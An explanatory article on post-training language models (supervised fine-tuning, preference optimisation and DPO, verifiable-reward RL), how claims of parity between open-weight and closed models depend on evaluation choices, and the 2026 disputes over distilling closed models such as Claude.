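# Open post-training pipelines and claims of parity with closed AI models: stages, evaluation and verification

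## What post-training does and what a parity claim says

Post-training is the training a language model receives after its long first phase of learning to predict text. It shapes how the model answers questions, reasons through problems and uses tools. Some developers release the result as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Others, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their leading models closed and sell access through their own service or a partner's. Developers of open-weight models regularly make parity claims, announcing that their model performs as well as a closed one. Whether to believe such a claim depends on details usually missing from the headline, starting with what the model could already do before post-training.

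### From predicting text to answering questions

A model that has completed only that first phase is called a base model. Given a stretch of text, it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and predicts again. It has learned facts, languages and a fair amount of mathematics, but its training hasn't singled out questions as text that needs an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, the largest base model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it correctly supplies George W. Bush, but then continues to the governor of Florida, then to John McCain, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

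*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* notes that base models also repeat the question, generate extra questions, add background nobody asked for, or answer incoherently. Some of this happens because, as *In-Context Alignment* (2023) points out, web pages often list a question beside related questions without answering any of them, so another question is a good prediction of what comes next.

Even so, base models often have the ability to answer. In that same work, a Llama 2 base model became comparable to strong fine-tuned chat models when each request followed about nine example exchanges. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply attempted an answer or just continued the text. Given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models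 improved with a template, which is fixed text that presents the question as part of a conversation with an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, probably, in the researchers' view, because their first phase of training already included question-and-answer pairs. Base models therefore differ before post-training begins, which matters when someone credits a post-training recipe with the result.

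Post-training makes the answering dependable, without examples or special framing from the user. It draws on three kinds of signal.

Most pipelines start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect requests and good responses, written by people or other models, and train the base model to reproduce the responses. The model learns form, such as replying to the request, stopping when the reply is complete, and laying out reasoning and tool calls in a consistent format. Lambert describes this stage as the basis of instruction-following. Its weakness is that it treats every example as equally good, so the model doesn't learn which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer.

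Preference optimisation trains a model on people's judgements of which response is better. Such judgements are useful because most people can say which of two letters of condolence is better, even though few can write the ideal one. The training can use these judgements directly or through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people prefer and then scores new ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which combines a reward model with reinforcement learning, was central to the success of ChatGPT. It mostly changes style and the subtler qualities of an answer, and Lambert credits it with a smaller gain in raw capability.

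Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks that can be graded without relying on taste, such as sums with a right answer or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, a program called a verifier marks each one, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. RLVR is the newest of the three methods, and it works best on mathematics, code and other tasks where answers are easy to check. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts the three as lessons in form, taste and judgment.

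*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after each step of post-training Llama 3.1 405B. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat test in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the model scored 30.4 after imitation, 49.8 after preference training and 51.4 after RLVR. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 63.4, 59.9 and 67.3. Preference training produced nearly all of the gain in chat but lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by 7.4.

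### Degrees of openness

"Open" covers several quite different kinds of release. The most limited provides only the weights. Outsiders can run the model, test it and train it further, but they learn little about how it was made. Even then, a developer may withhold the most useful part. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that Alibaba released its finished Qwen3 32B model but not the base model it was built from.

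Many developers publish a technical report along with the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes at length how the released model was designed, trained and tested. According to the report, post-training first produces separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trains a single model to take over their skills. A competent team can use a description like this to decide what to try, but it cannot repeat the run without the training examples.

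A fully open recipe includes the data, the code and the settings. The Tülu 3 release from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has all of these, plus the intermediate models and the evaluation code. This was unusual at the time. When Lambert and colleagues checked the public Chatbot Arena ranking in November 2024, none of the top 50 models had released its post-training data. Ai2's later Olmo 3 also opens the first phase of training. In its results tables, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists fully open models separately from open-weight ones and classes Llama 3.1 as open-weight. Tülu 3 therefore applies a fully open recipe to a base model, Llama 3.1, that is only open-weight.

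### The parts of a parity claim

When Ai2 announced its recipe, in Ai2's *Tülu 3*, it wrote that "anyone can post-train a model as good as GPT, Claude, and Gemini". Those are three product families, each with large and small members that change several times a year. The paper behind the announcement is more careful. Its overview table compares the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were cheaper models in their developers' ranges, and contains no Gemini at all. (The 405-billion-parameter version did face the full GPT-4o.)

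The choice of closed model can determine whether a claim of parity is true. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested how well models find known errors in research papers. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5% of them, while Claude Fable 5.1 found 51.9% and GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%. GLM-5.3 was therefore roughly level with Fable 5.1 but about 26 points behind Astra.

That comparison omits another condition, reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model may generate for itself before it answers. GLM-5.3 ran at its maximum setting and Fable 5.1 at medium. Claims about how good DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at mathematics mean little without this setting, because on problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament the model scored 31.7 with reasoning off, 94.0 on its high setting and 95.2 on its maximum.

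The choice of task matters just as much. At maximum effort, the same DeepSeek model repaired 80.6% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, it scored 57.9, far behind Gemini's 75.6 and well ahead of Opus's 46.2. These two benchmarks could be used to claim that the model matches, trails or beats a closed model.

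The harness, meaning the prompts, tools, budgets and scoring code used to run a test, can also affect scores. DeepSeek ran its models on coding tasks in its own framework, with two tools, at most 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. It is harder to notice when a comparison mixes scores from different harnesses. In the Tülu 3 comparison, the 70-billion-parameter model averages 76.2 over twelve tests and Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 75.3. Haiku's score on one of the twelve, BIG-Bench Hard, comes from Anthropic's own documentation, because the Ai2 harness could not produce a usable figure. Tülu 3 leads by 11.3 points on that test. Without it, the two averages are within 0.03 points of each other.

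Finally, a parity claim needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as parity. Lambert and colleagues describe the 0.9-point lead over Haiku as surpassing it, but they describe their largest model, which trails GPT-4o by the same 0.9 points (80.7 to 81.6), as performing competitively. Both descriptions are defensible, but if they had fixed a margin before the test, they would have had to treat the two gaps alike.

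A hypothetical example shows how these choices combine. One tester gives an open model and a closed model 100 short coding questions. The open model solves 96 and the closed model solves 98, so the tester calls them equal within a three-point margin, although the open model fails twice as often. A second tester gives both models 100 repairs that would each take an engineer a full day. The open model completes 30 and the closed model completes 60. A third tester uses the same repairs but runs the closed model on its lowest effort setting to save money. The closed model then completes only 32, and the tester reports that the open model has caught up. Two of the testers claim parity and one doesn't, though all three report their numbers accurately.

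*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) re-scored models on a cybersecurity benchmark, using different metrics for the same stages of work. On one stage, the median open-weight model led the median closed model by 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's own metric, but the median closed model led by 0.70 to 0.63 under the new one. The best open-weight model and the best closed model scored within 0.04 of each other on every new metric, so comparing only those two would have shown hardly any difference.

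### A matching model and a matching recipe

A claim about a model is easy to confuse with a claim about the recipe that produced it. Ai2's slogan is a claim about the recipe, namely that it will produce a model of a certain quality. But a finished model's scores also depend on its base model and on any stronger models it learned from.

Liu and colleagues show how the way a base model is tested can exaggerate the gain from post-training. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with no further training. It averaged 38.2 when given only the questions, 23.8 when four worked examples came first, and 0.0 with the template DeepSeek had used for its R1-Zero model. A team that measured its starting point with that last template could report a very large gain after training, but much of it would be ability that the base model already had and the unfamiliar template had suppressed.

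A strong teacher model has a similar effect. Ai2 trained the main post-trained versions of Olmo 3 partly on the outputs of leading open and closed models. For the preference stage of its reasoning models, it used answers from Qwen3 32B as good examples and answers from a tiny Qwen3 model as bad ones. The reasoning models come within one or two points of their Qwen3 counterparts overall, according to Interconnects. That is an achievement for a fully open project, but it is weaker evidence about whether the same recipe would have done as well without Qwen3 to learn from.

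The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a post-training recipe is a same-base comparison, in which two teams post-train the same base model and both results are tested with the same evaluation harness. In such a comparison on the 70-billion-parameter Llama base, Tülu 3 averages 76.2 and Meta's own post-trained version averages 74.1. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can make this comparison with those companies' closed models, because they do not release the base models. So even when an open model matches a closed one on a test, outsiders can, for now, only infer that the open recipe matches the closed one.

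### Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from Amazon in unusual detail. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. They trained it in eight stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. SFT came first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and following instructions. Three stages then trained the model as an agent, for general tool use, software work and web search, and RLHF came last. The SFT data are all public, and the team commissioned no new human annotation.

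The Amazon team used its own harness to test Rufus-Air and two other post-trained versions of the same base, the official GLM-4.5-Air and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, Rufus-Air scores 76.9 against 33.6 and 29.3. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the scores are 75.6, 73.9 and 72.4. The recipe evidently had a large effect on how well the model follows instructions and very little on its scientific knowledge.

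Chang and colleagues claim only that Rufus-Air is competitive with open models of similar size. Their results table has no column for a closed model, though one chat test in it uses an early GPT-4 as the fixed baseline. They call the recipe open and reproducible, and they name the datasets and print the settings for every stage. But they trained the model with two in-house adaptations of open-source software, and they don't offer that code or the finished weights for download in the abstract or conclusion. The recipe is therefore very well documented but not fully open by the stricter standard of Tülu 3.

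Claims of parity with closed models are harder to settle, even when the weights are public. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) calculated from DeepSeek's own figures that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released about two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests the model was about eight months behind.

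## Supervised fine-tuning and learning from stronger models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has the same next-token objective as the first phase of training. The text is different, because it now consists of example conversations, and only the assistant's share of each conversation counts towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a conversation with tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

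$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

Here p_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the actual next token, given all previous tokens. The mask m_t is 1 for tokens the assistant wrote and 0 for all others.

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to a weather service whether to take an umbrella to Porto tomorrow. The training example might start with 80 tokens of instructions describing the service and 15 tokens for the user's question. The assistant then reasons briefly and calls the service (45 tokens), the service returns a forecast (120), and the assistant recommends the umbrella (40). The model reads all 300 tokens, but only the assistant's 85 count toward the loss. The forecast still matters, because the model can't reliably predict the advice without it. If the forecast also counted toward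 the loss, training would push the model to guess what a weather service might return, which comes close to teaching it to invent results.

If the user then asks about Sunday, the longer conversation becomes a second example. In the Rufus-Air recipe, Chang and colleagues keep the first exchange as context, remove the assistant's earlier reasoning and train only on what the assistant writes after the new question. Across their dataset, masking leaves 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens to train on, or about 61%.

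### Making a data mixture

Developers rarely write these examples from scratch. The Amazon team combined 17 public datasets into a mixture of 9.01 million examples and kept their existing responses. It first converted the datasets to one format, repaired malformed reasoning markers and unfinished final turns, and dropped records with no assistant response. It then checked automatically for inconsistent masking and turns in an impossible order. The team also capped examples at 120,000 tokens and removed those that overlapped with test questions.

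The later stages depend on supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the expected answer format, since a verifier can only grade an answer it can extract. When reinforcement learning on code began, 98 to 100% of the model's replies already had the program in the expected place.

The balance of a mixture depends on what one counts. The table gives both shares that Chang and colleagues report, and the average number of trained tokens per example, calculated from their totals.

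| Category | Share of examples | Share of trained tokens | Trained tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 39.6% | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | 2,100 |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Maths | 12.7% | 29.4% | 6,900 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agent | 6.1% | 19.7% | 9,700 |

By number of examples, this recipe is mostly tool use and chat. Maths and coding-agent data make up only 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the trained tokens, because worked solutions and long software sessions are much longer than a single tool call. Token share is the better measure of how much each kind of data counts in training, since the loss is summed over tokens.

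The SFT stage of Tülu 3, from late 2024, shows how much these mixtures have changed. Ai2 used about 939,000 prompts, roughly a tenth as many examples as Amazon. They included 9,500 from expert workers, 100,000 from people's conversations with GPT-4, and about 220,000 maths problems that a language model wrote. To keep those problems varied, the team asked the model to write for different invented people, such as a machine learning researcher. Tülu 3 was built for fairly short answers. Its evaluations allowed at most 4,096 tokens per answer, less than the average maths example in Rufus-Air. A year later, Ai2's Olmo 3 also moved towards long reasoning, with a separate line of reasoning models.

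### What SFT achieved on its own

Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model averaged 72.6 after SFT, 1.5 points below Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model, and moved ahead only after the preference stage. Rufus-Air was ahead on some benchmarks after SFT alone, when Chang and colleagues compared it with the official GLM-4.5-Air, which has also been through reinforcement learning. Rufus-Air led by 24.2 points (57.8 to 33.6) on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, by 6.6 points on AIME 25, a set of 30 competition maths problems from 2025, and by 3.5 points on the 2026 set. It trailed by 5.7 points (68.2 to 73.9) on the science questions of GPQA.

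The instruction-following lead is far too large to be chance, but the maths lead is less certain. A lead of 6.6 points is two problems out of 30, and when the team ran the same SFT model twice on AIME 25 under the same conditions, the scores differed by 4.6 points. The lead on the 2026 problems is smaller than the gap between those two runs. The finished Rufus-Air scores 88.3 on AIME 25 against 90.8 for the SFT model, so seven further stages of training brought no measurable gain on this test. The team's view that SFT builds capability, and doesn't just prepare the model for reinforcement learning, seems right, at least for competition maths.

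The team trained for three epochs, or passes through the data mixture, on 512 GPUs, twice as many as any later stage used. The loss fell from 0.84 at the first step to 0.42 at the end of the first epoch, 0.38 after the second and 0.34 after the third. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 43% to 66% in the first epoch and to 71% by the end. But benchmark scores flattened within the first epoch and afterwards moved only within noise. In the later epochs, the model was getting better at predicting examples it had already seen. The team carried forward a version from a little over halfway through the run, so someone rerunning the recipe could probably save much of this stage's compute.

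### Copying a teacher

Most of the examples in such a mixture come from other models. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Some forms need the teacher's probabilities for every token. In on-policy distillation, for example, the teacher uses them to score the student's own attempts. SFT needs only the teacher's text, so it works with closed models that outsiders can query but not inspect.

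The mathematics shows what a student is aiming at. If y is an answer that the teacher p_T gives to a request x, the loss summed over the answer's tokens is, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy, measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and the student can't change it. The second measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's, and it reaches zero when the student reproduces the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Filtering the teacher's answers changes what the student learns to imitate. If a teacher solves a hard problem in three attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only the three correct solutions, the student learns from a version of the teacher that always solves that problem. A student can therefore outperform its teacher if someone can tell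 good answers from bad ones.

Chang and colleagues list the source of each of their 17 datasets and, for 12 of them, name the models that generated the content. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models, generated material for four datasets, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generated material for three. Other datasets contain material from Qwen3 models, Mixtral, and Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team says it had no in-house distillation teacher, but Rufus-Air was still trained on the outputs of many teacher models through public data, and all the named ones are open-weight.

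Even this unusually full list has gaps. One dataset has "Distilled" in its title, but its entry doesn't list a teacher model. Another derives from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, so a closed model may have contributed to Rufus-Air after all. The Tülu 3 team had excluded ShareGPT because its users never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations. The team also deleted data containing words such as "OpenAI", which could easily mislead a model about who made it.

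### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to distil ChatGPT produced models that seemed better than they were. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that human evaluators gave good ratings to models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The models' answers were fluent, confident and well organised, but they were less factual than ChatGPT's, and some were completely wrong despite resembling ChatGPT's in form. More imitation data brought the style closer, but broad imitation did not improve results on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and sometimes made them worse. A chat test based on readers' impressions could therefore have shown near-parity between two models with quite different knowledge.

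Distillation today often uses reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Unlike a bare answer, a trace shows how to break up a problem, check a step and start again after a mistake. SFT on public data, much of it traces, was enough for Rufus-Air to score about 90% on AIME. This result is hard to explain as imitation of style, because a program grades AIME by checking only the final answer.

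That doesn't refute the 2023 finding. Rufus-Air started from a much stronger base model than anyone could download in early 2023, and part of its maths score comes from that base. Its weak spot after SFT was GPQA, which draws heavily on scientific knowledge, and this is roughly what one would expect from Gudibande and colleagues' results. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because the next stage raised the GPQA score by 5.3 points by rewarding correct answers. Most likely, a student model can learn a way of working from traces more easily than it can learn facts.

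### The dispute over copying closed models

If traces are this useful, competitors have a reason to collect a closed model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's outputs. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial access from China. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The main targets were coding, tool use and agentic reasoning.

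Some details match the training methods described above. Anthropic says DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which would produce traces for SFT. It says other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as a reward model. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

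Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, which it based on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. The post acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method and that leading developers routinely use it on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation in a years-long debate about when ordinary industry practice becomes fraud. None of the three accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

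Even if every count is right, we can infer little from the number of exchanges about how much Claude's outputs contributed to the resulting models. Rufus-Air's mixture has nine million examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be under 2% of a mixture that size, while MiniMax's 13 million would exceed it. Measuring the effect would require training two models from the same base, one with the Claude data and one without, and only the accused companies can do that.

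In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Google and OpenAI had made similar complaints about Chinese companies in February. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the totals shouldn't be added.

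In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing US technology by distilling models that included Claude Fable 5 to make its new Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that K3 had launched on July 15, only 15 days after Fable 5 went public, and joked that training a frontier model that fast would be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Outside experts objected that officials had given no justification and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

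Xian's point about timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 was built on Fable 5 from the start. It is weaker against the possibility that Moonshot added Fable 5 data in a late round of SFT, which takes far less time than training a base model, and it doesn't apply to earlier Claude models. The window may also have been longer, since Anthropic first announced Fable 5 on June 9, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

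In September, three US agencies took the accusation further. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2 and a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi-K3. They also list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period. Later updates to V3 might explain some of this, but R1 can't have learned from either model because it came out well before them.

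China's foreign ministry told the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, did not immediately respond to ABC News' request for comment.

### What parity means when the closed model was the teacher

A claim that an open model matches a closed one can be true even if the open model was distilled from a stronger model, meaning trained on its outputs. If an open model fixes as many software bugs as Claude under the same conditions, a user who needs bugs fixed has no reason to care where its training examples came from. The user should care how far the result extends, because developers who distil a model choose which skills to collect examples of. If a student model trained on its teacher's code matches the teacher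 on coding tests, that is poor evidence about skills left out of the training data. A fair comparison of the two would include tasks very different from the likely training data.

A student model may or may not pick up its teacher's safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them, but Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that their imitation models became less toxic by copying ChatGPT's style. The difference may come from the training data. Their models imitated ChatGPT broadly, whereas a company that collects only coding sessions would gather few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. Either way, equal scores on capability tests don't establish that two models are equally safe.

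Dependence on a teacher affects claims about recipes more seriously, as with Olmo 3 and its Qwen3 teacher. A recipe that uses a closed teacher might also stop working if the teacher's developer cut off access. The dependence can also be indirect. One of Rufus-Air's sources, Toucan-1.5M, contains outputs from Kimi-K2. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right about Kimi-K2, some of GPT-4o's behaviour may have reached Rufus-Air through two intermediaries, without anyone at Amazon having queried GPT-4o. The amount is probably small, but using open teachers doesn't rule out this kind of inheritance.

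By training on its own attempts, a student model can improve in ways its teacher never demonstrated. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that because Chinese companies distil American models "they can never get ahead of us", as ABC News reports, but that would follow only if students did nothing but copy. Rufus-Air and one of its teachers, GPT-OSS-120B, offer a small test. After SFT, Rufus-Air was behind this teacher on all four benchmarks for which Chang and colleagues give both scores, by 0.6 points on IFEval, a simpler test of instruction following, 1.7 on AIME 25, 11.3 on IFBench and 11.9 on GPQA. After the remaining stages, it was ahead by 7.9 points on IFBench and 6.5 on IFEval, though still behind on the other two. The large gain on IFBench came from training on the model's own attempts. Small gaps mean little, because the teacher's scores come from other groups' tests and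 it was only one teacher among many.

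## Preference optimisation: direct methods and reward models

Unlike SFT, preference optimisation trains a model on choices between two answers to the same request. This training needs a formula that connects the choices to the quality of the answers, and most developers use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison.

### The Bradley–Terry model

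The formula assumes that each answer y to a request x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a request changes no prediction. An answer that scores 17 therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer to a different request that scores −4.

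A reward model estimates these scores, and is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF traditionally had two steps: fit a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual RLHF objective:

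$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here p_ref is the reference model, normally the model after SFT. The KL term measures how far the new model has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without this penalty, the model could settle on a single high-scoring answer, or drift towards text that the reward model can't score accurately.

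The first step is to write out the objective for a single request as a sum over all possible answers:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, p*, which takes the reference model and makes high-reward answers more likely:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

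The number Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of p*, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(p_θ ‖ p*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p_θ equals p*. So p* is the optimal policy for this reward.

Nobody can compute p* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the ideal policy:

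$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of p* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

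This is the same loss used to train the reward model, with the language model's own log-ratios as the rewards. Training needs only the probabilities of answers already in the dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate new text.

### A worked example

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses β = 0.1 in its standard setup. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the log-ratio later reaches +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, the chosen answer is about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has fallen to 0.474.

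The pair also has less influence on the next update, because its weight, which is one minus that probability, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.378. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.622, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

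The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. In experiments for *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers did fall during DPO. The lost probability moves to answers outside the dataset, and the loss does not measure their quality.

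### Where the pairs come from

In the original procedure, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each request and a person picks the better one. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so open projects often use an LLM judge instead.

In late 2024, Ai2's Tülu 3 used far more preference pairs than most public datasets had. For each request, the team collected answers from four models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. It then paired the answer that had the highest average rating with a randomly selected lower-rated one. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 334,302 such pairs. In a smaller test, each of five judges led to similar average scores, between 56.6 and 57.3.

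Some of the preference pairs included an answer from Tülu 3's own SFT model. Adding these on-policy pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers, probably because they covered mistakes the model was making. Adding new requests also helped, but adding more pairs for existing requests did not. Training on 383,000 pairs built from 64,000 requests worked about as well as training on 64,000 pairs built from the same requests.

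A year later, Ai2 tried to improve the same method for Olmo 3 with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and better models to write the answers. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), the new data did no better than the old. The team suspected that almost all the answers were now good, which left little difference between the chosen and the rejected one. When it deliberately made the rejected answers worse, the scores rose. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning.

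| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and better answer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Strong-model answers against weak-model answers, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair combined | 60.4 |

The pairs made without a judge use answers from Qwen3 32B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, as do the pairs for the reasoning models. They take very little work to make because Ai2 assumed that the larger model's answer is usually better.

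An experiment on Olmo 3's reasoning model shows how much the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters. The SFT model averaged 70.3. When Ai2 trained it further to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers, the average dropped to 64.5. When Ai2 instead used DPO to make it prefer the same answers to Qwen3 0.6B's, the average rose to 72.9. Ai2's explanation for the drop is that the model had already learned from better examples during SFT.

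*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which inspired this method, tested the idea on 21 datasets with different gaps in quality between chosen and rejected answers. The size of the gap strongly predicted the gain from training, up to a point after which larger gaps brought no further benefit. Some gaps didn't help at all. One suspected reason, which would fit Ai2's failed upgrade, is that when both answers are much better than anything the model can write, DPO pushes down the probability of good behaviour in the rejected answer.

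### Comparing public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public preference datasets under identical training settings. The two starting models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had already undergone SFT on Tülu 3's data. Tülu 3's preference data gave both models their best average over 14 benchmarks, raising Llama from 50.1 to 54.0 and Qwen from 56.6 to 59.6. The weakest dataset for Llama, a collection of code pairs, raised the model's average by less than 0.1. It improved the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered the score on a set of school science questions by about ten points.

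Tülu 3's preference data may have had an advantage, since both models had been trained on SFT data from the same project. Even so, the gain ranged from almost nothing to almost four points depending only on the choice of pairs. A developer who reports only that it "used DPO" omits most of what another team would need to know.

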